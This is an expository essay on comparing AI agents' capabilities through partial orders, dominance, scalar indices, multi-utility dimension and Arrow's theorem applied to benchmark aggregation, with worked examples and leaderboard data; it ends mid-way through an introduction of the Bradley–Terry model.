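# Partial Orders and Single Scores in Comparing the Capabilities of Agents, and the Limits of Measuring Agents More Capable than the Examiner

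## What does it mean for one agent to be more capable than another?

An agent is anything that carries out tasks and can do them well or badly, such as a person, a company, a chess program, or a large language model with access to a web browser. People who build, buy or regulate AI systems compare them mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. The public usually sees the results as a leaderboard, which ranks the systems in a single list. Often, though, one system is better at mathematics and another at repairing software, so neither is more capable overall, and they are not equally capable either. We can only say which is more capable once we specify the kind of task. A single list cannot show this, because it places any two systems either level or one above the other.

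### Profiles, dominance and order

The table gives hypothetical scores for three agents on three tasks, each marked out of 100. The last two columns average these scores using two different sets of weights.

| Agent | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Equal weights | Weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | 60 | 63.3 | 74 |
| B | 70 | 70 | 65 | 68.3 | 69 |
| C | 60 | 35 | 50 | 48.3 | 53 |

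An agent's performance profile is the list of its results, one for each task. One agent dominates another when it does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. A and B both dominate C, which a reader can tell without knowing what the tasks are or how much each matters. A leads B by 20 points on task 1 but trails it by 30 on task 2 and by 5 on task 3. Neither dominates the other, so A and B are incomparable.

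Mathematicians draw such an ordering as a Hasse diagram. Better agents go higher, and a line joins two agents when one ranks above the other with no agent in between. C is at the bottom, with lines going up to A and B, which are side by side with no line between them, so the diagram looks like a V. If we add a fourth agent, D, with results of 50, 30 and 45, C dominates it, so D goes below C with a line between them, and the V becomes a Y. We don't draw a line from D directly to A because the path through C already shows that A is better.

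X ≥ Y means that X is at least as capable as Y, so X's result is no lower than Y's on any task. Mwafise's *Machine Learning and Data Analysis Using Posets* gives the conditions that make such a relation a partial order. Reflexivity requires every agent to be at least as capable as itself. Transitivity requires that if X ≥ Y and Y ≥ Z, then X ≥ Z. Here, A ≥ C and C ≥ D, so A ≥ D. Antisymmetry requires that if X ≥ Y and Y ≥ X, then X and Y are the same. A partial order is a total order if it is also complete, meaning that X ≥ Y or Y ≥ X for every pair. The order here is only partial because neither A ≥ B nor B ≥ A holds.

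Comparing numbers task by task guarantees transitivity, but head-to-head contests don't. Mwafise notes that one sports team can beat another, which beats a third, even though the first can't beat the third. Rankings built from such contests, or from votes among tasks, can therefore be circular.

Antisymmetry fails when two different agents have identical results. If E scores 70, 70 and 65, exactly as B does, then B ≥ E and E ≥ B, even though B might be a person and E a program. The relation is therefore a preorder on agents, though it is still a partial order on their lists of scores. A preorder only has to be reflexive and transitive, so it allows ties. A leaderboard with two systems tied for second place is a complete preorder.

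A tie is different from incomparability. If each of E's results rose by one point, E would dominate B, so the smallest improvement across the board breaks the tie. But A and B would still be incomparable if each of A's results rose by one point, to 91, 41 and 61. "Incomparable" therefore doesn't mean "roughly equal", since each agent may be much better than the other on some results.

To turn the table into a single ranking, someone has to decide how much each task counts. Equal weights put B ahead of A, 68.3 to 63.3. Weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 put A ahead, 74 to 69. If tasks 2 and 3 share the remaining weight equally, A overtakes B when task 1's weight passes 7/15, or about 0.47. C comes below both under any positive weights. Each weighted average is a scalar index, meaning a single number for each agent. Here each one produces a linear extension, a total order that keeps every ranking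 in the partial order and also ranks the pairs it leaves unranked. The only two linear extensions for these agents are A, B, C and B, A, C, listed from most to least capable.

Weighting tasks equally still involves a choice, because the result depends on which tasks are on the list. Lin and Lin (2026) point out in *Balance of Benchmarks* that under equal weighting, a benchmark that appears twice in the list gains extra influence. If task 1 appears twice in the table above, the plain average is 70 for A and 68.75 for B.

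Adding a task to the list can end one agent's dominance over another, but it can't create dominance between two incomparable agents, because each is still ahead on at least one task. If the result on each task were an independent coin toss, one of two agents would dominate the other with probability 1/4 on three tasks and 1/512 on ten. Real results are far from independent, but adding tasks still makes dominance less likely. The broader the claim that one agent is more capable than another, the harder it is to support by dominance alone.

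Crossing profiles are easy to find among leading AI systems. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 62 on its index of coding ability and the same company's GPT-5.6 Sol 55. Astra was ahead on two of the component tests, by 56% to 37% and by 62% to 54%, and behind on another, DeepSWE, by 68% to 72%. Neither system dominates the other, so the two are incomparable. But if the other two tests shared the remaining weight equally, DeepSWE would need more than 77% of the weight for Sol to come out ahead, and few users would weight it so heavily. Calling two systems incomparable therefore doesn't show whether they are closely matched or whether most users' weightings would favor the same one.

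### Why a pair stays unranked

Sometimes there is too little data to compare two agents reliably, a problem that more testing would fix. Suppose each task in the table consists of 20 questions. A's score of 40 on task 2 then means 8 right answers, and C's 35 means 7. If A had got two more questions wrong, it would no longer dominate C. Two models may also have no tests in common. Lin and Lin's collection of developer-reported scores covers 354 model configurations and 148 benchmarks, but only 10.3% of the model-benchmark pairs have a score.

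If two agents really are better at different tasks, more testing will only make that trade-off clearer. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) compares seven standard methods of classifying data on 80 datasets by accuracy, training time and prediction time. The measures give conflicting rankings for many pairs of methods, as one would expect when greater accuracy takes more computation. Trade-offs can also occur within what sounds like one skill. *BAGEN* (2026) divides an agent's awareness of its budget into predicting whether a task is feasible, noticing failure early, and giving well-calibrated ranges. No model led on all three. On the puzzle game Sokoban, Google's Gemini had the highest score for predicting feasibility (61.9%, on a measure that balances false alarms against misses) but the lowest rate of ranges that hit their target (8.8%).

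When differences are small, it can be hard to tell a trade-off from noise. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, from the research group Epoch AI, put GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index but trailed Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 on the software version. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, a model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well on mathematics as one would expect of a model with a general score of 160, and less well elsewhere. Gaps of two or three points could be luck, but Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) had already found the software advantage, relative to the general index, in most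 generations of Claude models. An advantage that persists across generations is probably real, though the mathematics gap may be narrowing.

Sometimes people have all the data they want and still disagree about what should count as doing better. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) presents two leaderboards from one benchmark of 206 professional tasks. On the main one, GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 second with 16.4%. But safety filters stop some models from attempting certain tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). The alternative leaderboard leaves out those three fields and gives partial credit instead of all-or-nothing marks in law and finance. Kan and colleagues think either leaderboard is defensible as the correct one. A filter makes a model less useful to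 a biologist, but marking a refusal as a failure seems unfair if the aim is to measure intelligence.

OpenAI led on both versions, so the dispute did not affect first place. It matters more within biology, where Google's Gemini 4 Neon had the best results, probably because its rivals refused more often. Whether Neon is the most capable of them at biology depends on whether a refusal counts as a lack of capability, and testing them on another thousand biology tasks would not settle that.

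### Capability and score

Capability here means what an agent can achieve under stated conditions and with stated resources, including the time, tools and computing power it has and how the question is worded. A score records what the agent did achieve on a particular set of tasks, under a particular grader's rule. Scores are evidence about capability, but they can be too low if the model refuses a task or the prompt is clumsy, and too high if the model has memorised the answers.

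In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) define capability in a way meant to handle both kinds of error. A model can do X if, under some set of background conditions (prompts, settings, surrounding software), it reliably succeeds at X whenever doing X is the best explanation of its output. They use "trying" as shorthand for this last condition, without attaching a theory of mind to the word.

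Harding and Sharadin use a behavioural test for whether a model is doing the task it was given. Suppose a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" If it is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, and should stay the same when the question becomes "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" A model instructed to output 57 whatever the question would also answer the original question correctly, but it would fail this check. The evaluator asks many questions under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that fail the check, and looks for some set of conditions in which the model reliably gets the rest right.

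This complicates comparisons, because the same prompt may suit one model and hamper another. Harding and Sharadin would therefore look for the conditions in which each model does best. Percy Liang and colleagues instead held prompts fixed across models in their HELM evaluations, reasoning that prompts are part of what users do. Harding and Sharadin answer that what a model can do and what people can do with it are separate questions. Both seem worth asking, since a company whose staff will never tune a prompt has good reason to care about the fixed-prompt result. A statement of a capability should therefore include the conditions it depends on.

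A comparison also depends on what counts as part of the agent. When Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 the same coding score of 62, Astra was running in OpenAI's Codex and Fable in Anthropic's Claude Code, the companies' own software for coding agents. The tie is between two combinations of model and software, so it does not establish how the models would compare if they exchanged software.

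The definition also makes it safer to conclude that a model has a capability than that it lacks one. Reliable success under one set of conditions is enough to show that a model has the capability, but a model that fails under every set tried so far might still succeed under another. A claim that A is more capable than C usually depends on both kinds of conclusion, that A can do something and that C cannot.

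Even when the conditions are fixed, capability has to be inferred from the marks. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that anyone who makes this inference relies on a theory of capability, stated or not. A plain average assumes that every question is equally informative. Item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together, can assign different abilities to two AI models with equal accuracy, depending on which questions each got right. In an experiment with seven open models, Jo and Wilson found that one model had the same accuracy on two tasks but a lower estimated ability on one of them, because that task's questions were easier.

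They also doubt that errors in testing AI average out. Theories of human testing treat a person's mistakes as random noise around a true level. In their account, an AI system's observed result is its true level plus random noise and separate shifts from the wording of the question, settings such as the randomness of the output, and the surrounding context. Asking more questions in the same style reduces the noise but not the shifts.

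Jo and Wilson accept that engineers can legitimately use benchmarks as quick, rough measures of usefulness. But they argue that these users still make assumptions about which variation matters, and that the trouble starts when people use scores beyond their original purpose. That seems right for leaderboards in particular, since most of their readers had no part in choosing the tasks.

Two problems follow. The first is to determine when a single number can represent a whole profile, and what it distorts when it cannot. The second concerns the examiner, meaning whoever or whatever sets or grades the test. To interpret a mark of 90 on task 1, we have to assume that the examiner can devise the task and recognise a good answer. If the agent is more capable than the examiner at that task, the examiner may mark a right answer wrong or miss an error, and it is no longer clear what the 90 measures.

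## When can an ordering be written as a single number?

A function f that gives each agent a number represents an ordering when, for every pair of agents X and Y, X is at least as capable as Y (X ≥ Y) if and only if f(X) ≥ f(Y). The numbers must therefore rank every pair of agents exactly as the ordering does.

No function does this for the agents A, B and C, because A and B are better at different tasks. One of any two numbers is at least as large as the other, so scoring A and B would imply that one agent is at least as capable as the other, and neither is. The same reasoning rules out any ordering with an unranked pair. Circular rankings are also ruled out, since f(X) > f(Y) and f(Y) > f(Z) always give f(X) > f(Z). So only a complete and transitive ordering can have a representing function. Ties are allowed, because two agents can share a number.

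### A complete ordering that no number represents

For a finite group of agents, completeness and transitivity are also enough. We can build f by adding agents one at a time. The first gets 0. Each new agent gets the same number as any agent it ties with. If it ties with none, it gets a number between its nearest neighbours above and below, or beyond the end if it is the best or worst so far. Such a number always exists because there is a fraction between any two different numbers. The method also works for an infinite list. All possible computer programs can be put on such a list, since each is a finite string of symbols. Any complete and transitive ordering of programs therefore has a representing function.

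Some sets, such as the real numbers between 0 and 1, are uncountable, meaning that any list of their members leaves some out. The economist Gérard Debreu supplied the missing condition for these sets in 1954, and Hack (2024) gives roughly this version of it in *Order-theoretic models for decision-making*: a complete and transitive ordering has a representing function exactly when there is a countable (listable) set of reference points such that, whenever Y ranks strictly above X, some reference point ranks no lower than X and no higher than Y. Such a set of reference points is called order-dense. On the number line, the fractions serve as reference points.

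The lexicographic order fails this condition. Suppose a buyer scores agents on safety and speed, where each score can be any real number from 0 to 1, and looks at speed only when two agents have the same safety score. This ranks every pair and contains no cycles. If f represented this order, then at each safety level the fastest agent would get a higher number than the slowest, leaving a gap between the two numbers. Gaps at different safety levels couldn't overlap, because every agent at the higher level ranks above every agent at the lower one. Each gap would contain a fraction, so every real number from 0 to 1 would have a fraction of its own. This is impossible because the fractions can be listed in a sequence but the real numbers from 0 to 1 can't, so no such f exists.

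I don't expect this to be a problem for anyone comparing actual systems, because their scores are rounded. If both scores are whole numbers from 0 to 100, then 101 × safety + speed represents the buyer's ordering perfectly. With scores to one decimal place, the multiplier must be about 1,001, and with two decimal places, about 10,001. No multiplier is large enough if the scores can take any real value. Rizza notes that functions can also take values outside the real numbers. In a number system with infinitely small quantities, safety plus an infinitely small multiple of speed would represent the ordering.

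### Keeping the true rankings and adding others

An order-preserving index meets a weaker condition. If X dominates Y, then f(X) > f(Y), but a higher number need not mean dominance. Any weighted average with positive weights qualifies. An agent's highest score doesn't, because an agent with results of 90, 30 and 50 would tie with A (90, 40 and 60), which dominates it.

The drawback is that the index also ranks or ties incomparable pairs, and its values don't show which rankings reflect dominance. In the equal-weights average, A leads C because it dominates C, but B leads A because of the weights. The size of the gap doesn't distinguish the two cases either. An agent with results of 89, 40 and 60 averages 63, a third of a point less than A, which dominates it. B is five points ahead of A but doesn't dominate it. *Intergenerational Preferences and Continuity* (2024) notes that one cannot, in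 general, recover a partial order from an order-preserving function.

Hack's own example is Shannon entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. Suppose one forecast gives three outcomes probabilities of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, and another gives them 1/2, 1/2 and 0. Someone with one guess at the outcome is right two times in three under the first forecast and one time in two under the second. Someone with two guesses is right five times in six under the first and every time under the second. Which forecast leaves more uncertainty therefore depends on the number of guesses, and majorization, the partial order that Hack compares with entropy, does not rank the two. Entropy agrees with majorization on every pair that majorization ranks, but it also ranks this pair. The first forecast has an entropy of 1.25 bits and the second has 1 bit, so the first counts as more uncertain.

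Every partial order has at least one linear extension, as the mathematician Edward Szpilrajn proved in 1930. For a finite group, we can build one by choosing an unranked pair, X and Y, and putting X above Y. Transitivity then requires everything at or above X to rank above everything at or below Y. Adding these rankings can't create a circle, because a circle would need Y to have ranked at or above X already. Repeating these steps until no unranked pairs remain produces a linear extension. For infinite sets, the proof relies on the axiom of choice, so it shows that an extension exists but not how to construct one.

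The procedure works equally well if we put Y above X. *Generalizations of Szpilrajn's Theorem in economic and game theories* (2017) states as a corollary that, for any incomparable pair X and Y, one linear extension ranks X above Y and another ranks Y above X. The three agents have two linear extensions (A, B, C and B, A, C), and numbering the places 3, 2, 1 turns either into an order-preserving index. Larger sets can have many more extensions. Mwafise lists six for four items that form two separate ranked pairs, and ten agents that are all incomparable with one another have 3,628,800.

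Weighted averages can't produce all of these rankings. Suppose F scores 90 and 10 on two tasks, G scores 10 and 90, and H scores 40 on both. None dominates another. Whatever the weights, F or G averages at least 50 and H averages 40, so H never comes first. If we multiply the two scores and take the square root, H gets 40 and the others get 30. Both formulas are order-preserving for positive scores, so trying many sets of weights doesn't cover all the defensible rankings. Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues (2021), in *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?*, recommend non-linear formulas for problems where weighted sums miss some of the best trade-offs.

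### Several numbers in place of one

Economists face the same difficulty with people who can't rank every pair of options. *Utility representation of an incomplete preference relation* (Ok, 2002) represents such preferences with a list of numbers for each option. Applied to agents, this means X ≥ Y if and only if u(X) ≥ u(Y) for every function u in some family. Each function is like one judge's scores, and X ranks at least as high as Y only if every judge scores X at least as high as Y.

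For the three agents, the two weighted averages from the earlier table are together enough to reproduce the partial order exactly. C scores below A and B on both averages, while A scores above B on one and below B on the other. Either average alone would add a ranking between A and B that the partial order doesn't contain.

Evren and Ok (2011) showed in *On the multi-utility representation of preference relations* that a suitable family of functions always exists. One way to build it is to treat each agent Z as a threshold and give X a 1 if X ≥ Z and a 0 otherwise. If X ≥ Y, then by transitivity X passes every threshold that Y passes. Conversely, Y passes its own threshold, so if X passes every threshold that Y passes, then X ≥ Y. This construction uses as many functions as there are agents, so it barely summarizes the ordering, and it is more useful to ask how few functions are enough.

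The number of scores needed to represent an ordering of a finite group is the ordering's dimension, which Ben Dushnik and Edwin Miller introduced in 1941. They defined it as the smallest number of linear extensions such that X is above Y in the partial order exactly when X is above Y in all of them. Hodor, Micek and Trotter (2026), in *On dimension of posets excluding a standard example*, define it equivalently as the smallest d for which lists of d numbers, compared entry by entry, reproduce the ordering. A total order has dimension 1, and the ordering of A, B and C has dimension 2.

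Some small groups need three numbers per agent to represent their ordering. Suppose six agents attempt three pass-or-fail tasks. Three are specialists, who each pass only one task, and three are generalists, who each fail only one. No two specialists pass the same task, and no two generalists fail the same task. Each generalist dominates two specialists but is incomparable with the third, who passes the task that the generalist fails. *Finite multi-utility representable preferences and Pareto orderings* (Candeal, 2024) gives an ordering with this structure as an example that three numbers can represent but two can't.

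Two functions are not enough. In each of the three incomparable pairs, some function must put the specialist above the generalist, or the functions would wrongly imply that the generalist dominates. With two functions, one of them must do this for two pairs. Suppose these are pairs 1 and 2. That function puts specialist 1 above generalist 1, and specialist 2 above generalist 2. But generalist 1 dominates specialist 2, and generalist 2 dominates specialist 1, so specialist 1 would have to be above itself. By the same argument, 2d such agents on d tasks need d numbers. Mathematicians call these orderings standard examples.

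*Standard Examples as Subposets of Posets* (2013) cites Hiraguchi's theorem, which limits the dimension of an ordering of four or more items to half the number of items. Ten numbers per agent can therefore reproduce every dominance relation among 20 agents, even if they have taken a hundred tests. But those numbers may only be places in artificial rankings that don't measure any skill. According to *Planarity and dimension I* (2025), computing the dimension, which is the fewest numbers needed per agent, is NP-hard. This makes a fast general method very unlikely, and even approximating the dimension is hard.

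Some orderings that aren't standard examples also need many numbers. Hodor and colleagues studied orderings of n items that don't contain the six-agent pattern above. They proved that the largest possible dimension grows at least about as fast as the cube root of n, and no faster than about n to the power 2/3. OpenAI's ChatGPT-6 Astra found the proofs.

Using more than one number can represent incomplete orderings but not circular ones. *Partial representations of orderings* (2024) points out that any relation represented by a family of functions must be transitive. Extra numbers also don't help much with the lexicographic order of safety and speed. Hack notes that the lexicographic order on the plane has dimension 1 in Dushnik and Miller's sense because it is total, but representing it takes uncountably many real-valued functions.

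### How often are two agents comparable?

The earlier coin-toss odds for three and ten tasks follow from a general formula. Suppose two agents attempt d tasks. Their scores are continuous, so ties have probability zero. Results on different tasks are independent, and on each task the two agents are equally likely to do better. The first agent wins all d tasks with probability (1/2)^d, and so does the second. Both can't happen at once, so the probability that one agent dominates the other is 2 × (1/2)^d, or 2^(1−d).

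Real results aren't independent. In a simple model of their dependence, the gap between two agents on each test is the sum of a general gap, the same on every test, and a specific gap for that test. The general gap and the d specific gaps are drawn independently from the same bell curve centred on zero. The first agent dominates when every specific gap is larger than minus the general gap. Minus the general gap follows the same bell curve as the d specific gaps, so it is smaller than all of them with probability 1/(d + 1). The second agent is equally likely to dominate, so the probability that one agent dominates the other is 2/(d + 1).

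| Number of tests | Independent results | Half of the variation shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 6.25% | 33% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 18% |

Twenty agents form 190 pairs. We should expect fewer than one of these to be comparable on ten independent tests, but about 35 in the model with a general gap. Dominance can therefore still rank some pairs on a long list of tests, though most pairs remain unranked in both cases.

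Allmendinger and colleagues derived the formula for independent results and also measured how many options remain undominated as the number of criteria increases. In randomly generated problems with 1,024 candidate solutions each, under 5% of the candidates were undominated with two criteria and about half with seven. With 20 criteria, more than 99% were undominated, so discarding the dominated candidates would eliminate very few.

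### In defence of an index

A hospital that can afford only one system has to pick A or B, and knowing that they are incomparable doesn't help it choose. Hack shows that in any set of options, the one with the highest order-preserving index is undominated, because any option that dominated it would have a higher index. So a buyer who uses a weighted average with positive weights will at least never pick a system that another one on offer beats on every measure, even if the weights are questionable.

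An index also keeps a series of choices consistent. Suppose a company switches from A to B, which seems acceptable because neither dominates the other. Later it switches from B to a third system, which scores 89, 39 and 59. Neither of these dominates the other either, but the third system is worse than A on every task. A fixed index prevents this, because the company would switch to B only if B's number were at least as high as A's, and A's number is higher than the third system's. The company could also prevent it by refusing any system worse than one it has already given up, so this is a reason to be consistent more than a reason to use any particular index.

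An index may still leave two agents tied. F and G, with their scores of 90 and 10 in opposite orders, both average 50. Hack calls an index "injective" if it gives two items the same number only when the ordering itself ties them. A buyer whose index isn't injective needs another rule to break such ties.

These seem to be good reasons to use an index for choosing, as long as whoever runs the comparison declares the formula in advance. Football leagues often separate teams level on points by goal difference, which misleads nobody because the clubs know the rule before the season starts. Someone who sets the weights after seeing the results can choose whether A or B wins. Even when the formula is declared in advance, the result shows only that A came first under those weights. That can be useful to a buyer whose needs match the weights, but it doesn't follow that A is more capable than B.

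### A checklist for reading an index

- Is the ordering incomplete? Compare the two profiles behind the numbers. If each agent is ahead on some task, the formula and its weights decided which one ranks higher.
- Do the comparisons run in a circle? If X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, any index must contradict at least one of those results, and adding more indices won't help.
- Does any scale of real numbers fit? Rounded scores avoid the mathematical obstacle, but an absolute priority needs a large enough weight. If safety counts only ten times as much as speed, an 11-point gain in speed outweighs the loss of a point of safety.
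- Is the spacing arbitrary? If the numbers 1, 2 and 3 represent a ranking, so do 1, 2 and 100, so the order alone gives no meaning to the size of a gap.

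## What goes wrong when many results are combined into one ranking?

Most leaderboards combine results with a weighted average. If agent A does at least as well as agent B on every task, A never ranks below B, whatever non-negative weights are used. But if B does better on even one task, putting all the weight on that task ranks B above A. In that case, a claim that A ranks above B depends partly on the weights.

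How much this matters depends on how far rankings move under weights that someone might reasonably choose. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, calculated the effect of replacing some of a task's correct answers with random ones. Every model's score on that task would move towards the chance level in the same proportion, so the models would stay in the same order on that task but with smaller gaps between them. Randomizing half the answers would therefore have the same effect on the overall ranking as halving the task's weight.

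They tried this on 100 leading models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averages six tests, and searched for the combination of spoiled answer keys that changed the ranking most. Even when they left at least half of every key intact, so that no test could count more than twice as much as another, 13% of the pairs of models changed order and one model moved about 45 places. This is close to a worst case, and most changes of weights would alter the ranking less.

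When tasks are weighted equally, those with more widely spread scores have more influence on the ranking. If models range from 10 to 90 on one test and from 80 to 85 on another, the first test largely determines the ranking. A benchmark designer can avoid this by using only each model's rank on each task, but that creates a different problem, which economists know from voting theory.

### Arrow's theorem with tasks as voters

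In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining voters' rankings satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions. Zhang and Hardt apply his theorem to benchmarks by treating models as candidates and tasks as voters. *Beyond Arrow* treats metrics such as accuracy and speed as the voters. For a benchmark, the conditions mean the following:

- Universal domain: the method works for any combination of task rankings, so the designer assumes nothing in advance about which models do well where.
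- Social ordering: the result is a complete and transitive ranking, possibly with ties. A leaderboard needs this.
- Weak Pareto: if X ranks above Y on every task, X ranks above Y overall.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the overall order of X and Y depends only on how each task ranks those two. Adding or removing a third model can't swap them.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no single task whose ranking always prevails. If there were, the benchmark would in effect be one test.

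With at least three models and a finite number of tasks (two or more), no method meets all five conditions.

A special case shows why. Suppose a method treats all tasks alike and all models alike, satisfies independence, and is given three tasks. Then a 2–1 split between the tasks must always have the same effect. Either the majority wins, the minority wins, or the two models tie. Now let the tasks rank three models a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. Two tasks put a above b, two put b above c, and two put c above a. If the majority wins, the result is a circle, which is not a ranking, and if the minority wins, it is the same circle in reverse. If 2–1 splits are ties, consider tasks that rank the models a, c, b; a, b, c; and b, a, c. Here a ties with b, and b ties with c, so a must tie with c. But all three tasks put a above c, so weak Pareto requires a to rank higher. Arrow's full theorem doesn't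 assume equal treatment of tasks, only that none of them is a dictator.

The theorem doesn't apply to averages of scores, which use more information than rankings do, but averaging assumes that a point on one task is worth some fixed number of points on another. Methods that use only rankings have to give up one of the theorem's conditions. Majority voting between pairs of models can produce cycles, where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Ordering models by their average place always produces a ranking, but it violates the independence condition.

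### Cycles and reversals on a real benchmark

Both failures occur in data from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The HELM project ran 23 language models on it and recorded several metrics for each. *Beyond Arrow* gives these results for three of the models on formal logic. Higher is better for accuracy, and lower is better for time and length.

| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
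|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length. Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time. GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Each metric ranks the three models consistently, but a majority vote across the metrics produces a cycle, so it gives no ranking. A majority vote also ignores how large each difference is. GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 by being 0.08 seconds faster and a fraction of a byte shorter, although its accuracy is 25 percentage points lower, a trade few users would accept.

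*Beyond Arrow* found at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects, but this doesn't make cycles typical. The search covered every set of three of the 22 models and three of the six metrics, up to 30,800 combinations per subject, and a subject counted if any one of them produced a cycle. In a broader test of 198,702 combinations of models, metrics and subjects, majority voting gave a consistent ranking 93.65% of the time, compared with an expected 66.64% for random rankings.

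Reversals have a different cause. Adding a model can change the order of two others, as an example from Zhang and Hardt shows. Three models rank X, Y, Z from best to worst on four tasks, Y, Z, X on three tasks, and Z, X, Y on two. If a model earns a win each time it outranks another on a task, X and Y have 10 wins each and Z has 7. A new model then finishes immediately below Y on all nine tasks. This gives Y nine more wins but X only six, so Y now leads X by 19 to 16, although their order is unchanged on every task. A company could exploit this by entering a slightly worse version of its own model.

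On the MMLU subject of high school world history, *Beyond Arrow* ranked the 15 most accurate models by their average place on accuracy, time and length. Claude 3 Opus came third, ahead of Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Adding Llama 2 to the ranking moved Claude 3 Opus down to fifth, behind both. Llama 2 was less accurate than all 15 models, but it was faster than Claude 3 Opus and slower than GPT-3.5, so it lowered Claude's place on speed but not GPT-3.5's. In 44 of the 57 subjects, adding one model reversed the order of at least one pair among the original 15.

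### When majority voting gives a consistent ranking

*Beyond Arrow* treats these failures as a reason to check the data before aggregating, since a sensible ranking may still be possible. Arrow's universal domain condition requires a method to handle every possible combination of rankings, but real metrics don't produce every combination. If the rankings have any one of three kinds of structure, majority voting meets the other four conditions.

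The best known condition that prevents majority cycles is single-peakedness. Rankings are single-peaked if we can line up the models so that each metric ranks one model highest and, on either side of it, ranks models lower the further away they are. On the MMLU subject of human aging, the newer of two GPT-4 versions was the most accurate, GPT-3.5 was the fastest, and the older GPT-4 gave the shortest answers. These results are single-peaked with the older GPT-4 in the middle of the line. It beats each of the other models on two of the three metrics, and GPT-3.5 beats the newer GPT-4 on two, so the majority ranking is consistent, with the older GPT-4 first, GPT-3.5 second and the newer GPT-4 last.

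Single-peakedness rules out cycles because the middle model of any three never comes last. Any metric that ranks an outer model above the middle one must also rank it above the other outer model. So an outer model that beats the middle one on most metrics also beats the other outer model on most metrics. A cycle of three would need an outer model that beats the middle one but loses to the other outer model, so it cannot occur. In the formal logic example, each of the three models came last on one metric, so no arrangement was single-peaked.

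Rankings are group-separable if every set of models can be split into two groups so that each metric ranks one group entirely above the other. The metrics may disagree about which group is better. In the strictest form of distance restriction, no two metrics disagree about more than one pair of models. The guarantees for single-peaked and group-separable rankings hold only with an odd number of metrics, which prevents tied votes.

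*Beyond Arrow* tested 3,486 combinations of model sets and metric sets. Single-peakedness held in all 57 subjects for 1,426 of these combinations, or 40.9%. It held for 99.0% of the combinations that used only accuracy metrics and 33.1% of those that included time or length. The 99.0% figure is weak evidence that different abilities can share a ranking, because the four accuracy metrics compare the same answers to the same key under slightly different matching rules.

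| Three metrics used | Single-peaked | Consistent majority ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Three for accuracy | 99.98% | 100.00% |
| Two for accuracy, one for efficiency | 82.39% | 99.94% |
| One for accuracy, two for efficiency | 39.79% | 80.84% |

These percentages count individual subjects separately. The 99.94% in the middle row is probably so high because two accuracy metrics that almost always agree form a majority, so the result is close to a plain accuracy ranking and the efficiency metric hardly matters. The last row is a better guide to what happens when the voters measure different things.

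Such structure was rarer in the earlier comparison of seven classification methods by accuracy, training time and prediction time. None of the 80 datasets was single-peaked, and four were group-separable. Majority voting still gave a consistent ranking on 40 datasets, since these conditions guarantee consistency but are not required for it. On another 21, the full ranking was inconsistent but one method beat each of the others, which is enough for someone who only needs to choose one.

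### More varied tasks, less stable rankings

Whenever one agent does better on some tasks and another does better on others, the task weights determine which ranks higher, so we should expect benchmarks with more varied tasks to have less stable rankings. Zhang and Hardt measured the strength of this relationship.

Their measure of diversity is 0 when all tasks rank the models the same way and about 1 when the rankings are random. For seven benchmarks that average scores, they compared diversity with the share of pairs of models whose order they could reverse by spoiling answer keys, this time almost without limit. The correlation was 0.96 in a plot that also included artificial benchmarks at both extremes. The Open LLM Leaderboard had a diversity of 0.82, and 54% of its pairs could be reversed. SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, had a diversity of 0.13, and 12% of its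 pairs could be reversed. As a check, they split the ImageNet image-recognition test into 20 random parts and treated each as a task. The parts measured nearly the same thing, and the ranking barely changed.

For 11 benchmarks that rank models by counting wins, they took the top fifth of the models and searched the rest for additions that would change the order most. The correlation with diversity was weaker, at 0.61, perhaps because some scores were missing and had to be estimated. But on more than half of these benchmarks, the additions moved at least one model by half the length of the list or more.

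The instability comes from combining varied results into a single order, but that doesn't mean designers should prefer uniform tasks. One task copied 100 times gives a perfectly stable ranking but no more information than the original task.

### Ratings from head-to-head contests

In chess, or when people vote between two chatbots' answers, the data are wins and losses instead of scores on tasks. These wins and losses can also form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) shows that when the votes of three raters, each with consistent preferences, are combined, each of three agents can beat one rival by two votes to one and lose to the other by the same margin.

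The usual way to turn such results into a list is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each player i a strength θᵢ and sets

P(i beats j) = e^θᵢ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ).

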